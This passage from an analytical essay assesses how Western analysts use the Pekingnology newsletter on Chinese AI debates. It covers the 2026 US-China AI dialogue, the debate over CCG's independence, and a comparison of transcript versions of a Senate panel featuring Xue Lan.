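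The two texts are compatible, since Xue can think that the countries compete over how well they use AI and still share an interest in its safety. Even on the panel he described a race, though one with more participants. In the Tsinghua speech he discusses safety in the form of audits, liability rules and human control, but mostly as something a country needs before people will adopt AI. A foreign analyst who quoted only one of these texts could present Xue as an advocate of cooperation or as a strategist for Chinese advantage, depending on which one they chose.

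### Cai Fang on jobs

The Sanders panel discussed jobs only briefly. Krueger said that people depend on work to feed themselves and that nobody had a plan for a world in which AI does all the jobs. Cai Fang's article in Study Times at least begins to outline one. As Pekingnology summarises it, Cai suggests that China could move from minimum wages to living wages, pay a pension to all older people whether or not they had paid contributions, and widen income support with universal basic income as a reference point.

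These are options for China to consider, and Cai's case for them does not depend on superintelligence arriving. He is concerned with how people will live if AI disrupts their work, which neither Zeng nor Xue discusses at length.

### What the governments agreed in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and China's foreign ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* noted that the White House had not yet formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks and said the goal would be to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

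The talks took about four months to begin. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during a recent round of trade consultations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already met on AI in 2024, so this was the first dialogue only under the trade mechanism. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi's state visit that week, the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

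The two accounts again differed. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry still called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the two sides to share testing methods and alert each other directly to serious incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what counted as an incident.

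Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the shared sentence from Lima, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it is one American official's account, and in the same interview he also described the agreement more narrowly, as covering "major" military operations. After Lima, it would be prudent to see Beijing's wording before calling it a joint commitment.

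It is unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue took place. The governments had announced no date for it by 17 November, and AsiaOne's report on Bessent's interview did not mention it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

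## How Western analysts use Pekingnology and how reliable it is

Wang says that no other newsletter from the Chinese mainland has as many overseas subscribers as Pekingnology, or as much influence on Westerners who work on China, but he gives no figures for its rivals. CSIS reported nearly 12,000 subscribers some time after Wang visited the United States in autumn 2023, and FPRI reports nearly 20,000, presumably at a later date. Both numbers probably came from Wang.

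Wang names The New York Times, The Washington Post, Bloomberg and The Guardian among the outlets that have quoted Pekingnology, and says that a British business council ranked it second among ten essential newsletters on China. He also keeps a public spreadsheet of mentions since 2021, which he built with ChatGPT's help. It covers Pekingnology, The East is Read and the editors of both newsletters, and it counts recommendations and republished pieces as well as citations. Even if every entry is correct, the total is a poor measure of how far analysts rely on the translations. Measuring that would require reading the articles to see what each one used.

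### Two cases

Analysts can misreport Wang's inferences as Beijing's position, as Geopolitechs did with the H20 post. The post included the ministry's actual words, but Geopolitechs probably used Wang's inference because it was shorter and made a better story.

In the other case, Wang corrected someone else. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post (SCMP), a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that a Chinese military laboratory had physically linked its AI system to Ernie, the language model of the technology company Baidu. Wang writes in *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*, his April 2025 Pekingnology review of the newspaper, that the story took HK$36 billion off Baidu's market value in a day and that he published a rebuttal early the next morning, when nobody else had. By his account, the SCMP corrected the article that afternoon. The laboratory had only tested its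 system on Baidu's model, and there was "no dedicated line between the two".

Wang's post may not have caused the correction. The correction, as he quotes it, doesn't mention him, and Baidu, with HK$36 billion at stake, had good reason to complain to the paper directly. But he had identified the error before the paper admitted it, which matters more than who gets the credit when the story is about AI and the Chinese military.

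Western institutions also use Wang himself as a source. CSIS introduced him to its listeners as a "rising star" among Chinese public intellectuals, and the US State Department invited him to join its visitor programme in 2023. These invitations show that people in Washington want to hear from him, but they could be made without checking his translations, so they aren't evidence that the translations are accurate.

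Published criticism of Pekingnology is scarce, apart from a few complaints by readers. Critics have written much more about CCG.

### The dispute over CCG

Critics ask whether CCG is connected to the Communist Party's united front work, which means cultivating influential people outside the Party, in China and abroad. *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (Grünberg and Stec, 2024), a report for the German research institute MERICS, describes CCG as private and without official affiliation, but says its independence "needs to be treated with caution". The report classes CCG as an unofficial diplomat that explains Beijing's positions to foreigners and tests their reactions without committing the government to anything.

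Grünberg and Stec call the links "possible" and concede that they have no direct confirmation. Their evidence concerns the Western Returned Scholars Association, a body for Chinese people who have studied abroad, which says that the Party's United Front Work Department guides it. CCG's president, Henry Huiyao Wang, sat on the association's council until 2021, 13 years after CCG was founded.

Other evidence suggests a closer connection. The USC U.S.-China Institute's undated page *Western Returned Scholars Association delegation visits USCI* describes CCG as a think tank that the association created. CCG said in 2015 that one of the association's committees had helped initiate it. In 2023 CCG retracted this and denied that the association had founded, run or financed it. It explained that private think tanks face strict legal requirements, and that its staff had claimed the most respectable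 connection they could find.

This is plausible, because the rules are as strict as CCG suggests. According to Grünberg and Stec, a private think tank needs an official sponsor, which reviews its ideological work, staffing and foreign exchanges. The think tank can lose its registration if the sponsor withdraws. But readers who accept CCG's explanation must also accept that its earlier account of its origins was untrue. The association is clearly loyal to the Party. In June 2026 Wang Huning, one of the Party's most senior leaders, told the association's new board to uphold the Party's leadership, according to China Daily's *Wang Huning urges greater role for overseas students, scholars in serving China* (2026).

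None of this shows that a Party department chooses what Pekingnology publishes. The stronger reason for caution is that everyone who publishes from Beijing faces political limits. Grünberg and Stec write that even private think tanks are under political supervision, and that the authorities forced Unirule, a respected independent institute of economists, to close in 2019. After his years at Xinhua, Zichen Wang must know roughly where the limits are, and he could keep within them without instructions.

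Other evidence suggests that Wang writes independently. He says he started the newsletter without approval, though this rests on his word. His posts are public, and some of them would irritate officials. In the High-Flyer post he predicted that Beijing would take undeserved credit for DeepSeek. In the SCMP review he wrote that the mainland "has been unable to establish a robust English-language news platform", a criticism that covers his former employer, and that people often take the government's figures "with a pinch of salt". In 2023 he publicly corrected two Chinese academics whose claims about ChatGPT made the United States look bad, which a propagandist would not have done.

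Grünberg and Stec offer three explanations for why some Chinese commentators depart from the official line. The commentator may be brave, the authorities may tolerate some dissent because it is useful to them, or the authorities may have arranged for a friendly figure to criticise China a little so that foreigners believe the rest of what that person says. Wang's criticisms are mild enough to fit all three. The third explanation is hard to test because every criticism of Beijing would count as further evidence of Beijing's control.

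Analysts can better judge a post's reliability by considering what Beijing has at stake in it. Wang's reading of the H20 statement is worth checking because it suited Beijing, implying that China owed Washington nothing for the chips. There is much less reason to doubt Cai Fang's article on pensions.

### What one scholar's views can show

Even a perfect translation of Xue Lan conveys only one man's views. Given his committee post, officials probably hear his arguments, but they may not accept them. Cai's article shows that a prominent economist could use a Party newspaper to propose pensions for all older people, but not that the finance ministry would pay for them or that most Chinese economists agree.

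An American analyst chooses which passage of such a text to quote, but only after a Chinese outlet and Pekingnology's editors have made their own selections. The outlet had to be willing to print the text, which excludes views considered too risky to publish. Pekingnology's editors then picked it from a huge amount of other material, often because of news abroad. That probably favours subjects Americans are already asking about, such as DeepSeek or AI safety talks, over those that occupy Chinese officials from day to day.

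Grünberg and Stec advise readers to ask whom a message was for, because messages in a foreign language or on a foreign platform are more likely to be "deliberately curated". By this test, Cai's article is better evidence of debate inside China than Xue's remarks to Sanders, because Cai wrote in Chinese for readers who included officials. Grünberg and Stec add that even texts published only in Chinese are an imperfect guide to what people inside the government are discussing.

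A reader who had seen only Pekingnology's post on the Sanders panel would have encountered two scholars, both strongly in favour of cooperation, and might have taken them as typical. Specialist AI newsletters reduce this problem, mostly by covering more people. For example, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reported the narrower proposals from Xiao Qian and others in May 2026.

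ChinaTalk adds reporting and outside analysis to its translations. It reported the analyst's estimate of DeepSeek's chips, which is more useful for understanding the company's models than a 2020 interview about its parent company. Jeff Ding's ChinAI has translated Chinese writing on AI for years, so readers can check past issues to see whether an argument is new. These newsletters are selective too, and none is a survey of Chinese opinion. But an argument that appears in several of them, made by scholars at different institutions, is less likely to be one person's preoccupation.

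### Two versions of the Sanders panel

The Sanders panel is a good test of Pekingnology's accuracy because there are two published versions of what Xue said. Pekingnology transcribed the whole event, while Xue's own institute at Tsinghua, I-AIIG, published only his exchanges with Sanders, under the title *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Where the two differ, the livestream's machine-made captions can help settle what was said. Another site reposted them as *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*. The captions are full of errors (Xue appears as "Dr. Schu"), but these are transcription mistakes, not attempts to improve anyone's remarks.

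| | Pekingnology | Tsinghua University's I-AIIG | Livestream captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a change we must learn to... | "cope with" | "embrace" | "cope with" |
| Avoid heavy punishment... | "when it may not work" | "when nudge may work" | "when not may work" |
| Where the two countries could cooperate | "safe zones and areas" | "areas" | "safe zones and areas" |
| Question before Xue's answer on the AI race | Lessons from history | Geopolitical rivalry | Lessons from history |
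| Exchange about children | Included | Left out | Included |

Pekingnology's one serious mistake here is about punishment. In its version, Xue wants governments to avoid heavy penalties that would be ineffective, while in Tsinghua's he wants them to avoid heavy penalties where a nudge, or gentle pressure, would be enough. Tsinghua's version fits much better with the rest of what he says about agile governance. The captions are nonsense at this point, but software might well have transcribed "nudge" as "not". Pekingnology's transcriber probably started from similar text and turned it into a sentence that made sense.

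Elsewhere the captions support Pekingnology. "Embrace" is a warmer word than "cope with", and Tsinghua's text also lacks Xue's opening statement that China recognises the risks of AI. Pekingnology's wording on the AI race and the "safe zones" also closely matches the quotations in Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026).

The Tsinghua and Pekingnology versions differ most in what prompted Xue to reject the idea of a US–China race. In Tsinghua's version, Sanders reminds Xue that he once called geopolitical rivalry "the big elephant in the room" and asks him how countries can cooperate. In Pekingnology's, Sanders asks what history teaches about facing an existential crisis, and Zeng Yi answers. Sanders is turning to the Americans when Zeng tells him that Xue wants to add something. The captions match Pekingnology's sequence.

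Tsinghua most likely published a script prepared before the event. Xue introduces his remarks as a reply to the senator's question about "the geopolitical situation", which makes more sense if he had the elephant question in front of him. If so, Tsinghua's text is a good record of what Xue planned to say but a poor record of the conversation. This matters for interpreting him because, at the event, he interrupted a US senator's planned order to make the point about the race.

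A separate news item from the institute, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), does include the "safe zones". But it also reports that Xue proposed mutual recognition of standards and shared systems for monitoring risk, neither of which he mentions in Pekingnology's transcript. Pekingnology is the better source for quotations from the panel, except for the sentence on punishment.

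Pekingnology is less reliable on the event's date, which it gives as "Friday (April 30)". Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported that the event took place on the evening of Wednesday 29 April in Washington, when it was already Thursday 30 April in China. Pekingnology's date is therefore correct for Beijing, but the weekday is wrong in both cities. In the SCMP review, Wang similarly dates the fall in Baidu's shares to "Monday, January 14", but 14 January 2024 was a Sunday.

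### The standard Wang applies to others

In his review of the SCMP, Wang gives his fullest account of what he expects from people who write about China. He criticises nine of the newspaper's science stories. His main example is a March 2025 article about a Chinese device for cutting undersea cables, which the headline said "could reset the world order". The SCMP had based the story on a single paper in a Chinese engineering journal. Wang objects that the SCMP presented an early design as a finished device, asked no outside expert about it, did not link to the paper and treated the work of a few engineers as an act of the Chinese state. He says the story misled Bloomberg, CNN and MERICS, among others.

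His best point, taken from the paper itself, is that the engineers had tested the cutter in a tank, while the SCMP wrote of a device able to cut cables 4,000 metres down. His case against the journal is weaker. The journal charges authors a fee and promises them a decision within five working days, which is suspicious, but he also relies on anonymous complaints from a review website, one of them almost ten years old.

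Pekingnology meets some of these standards. It names its Chinese sources, and for this review Wang uploaded the papers, which otherwise require a subscription. It does worse on outside experts, since its posts on Xue, Cai and High-Flyer each present one person's account with no independent specialist to question it. Wang's complaint about engineers and the state also applies to Pekingnology readers who attribute a professor's views to "Beijing".

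The review has errors of its own, including two in translation. Wang accuses the SCMP of hiding how small the cutter was, although the article's first sentence calls it "compact". He also writes that the entire device weighed 5.14 kilograms and that its "fuel tank" held 450 millilitres. The Chinese gives 5.14 kilograms as the weight in water (水中质量), where buoyancy makes things lighter, and 450 millilitres as the volume of oil inside the device (内部充油容积). The cutter is electric and has no fuel tank, and the oil probably protects it from the pressure of deep water. Neither mistranslation affects his point about the test tank. Wang printed the Chinese phrases in brackets after his English, so readers of Chinese can catch both.
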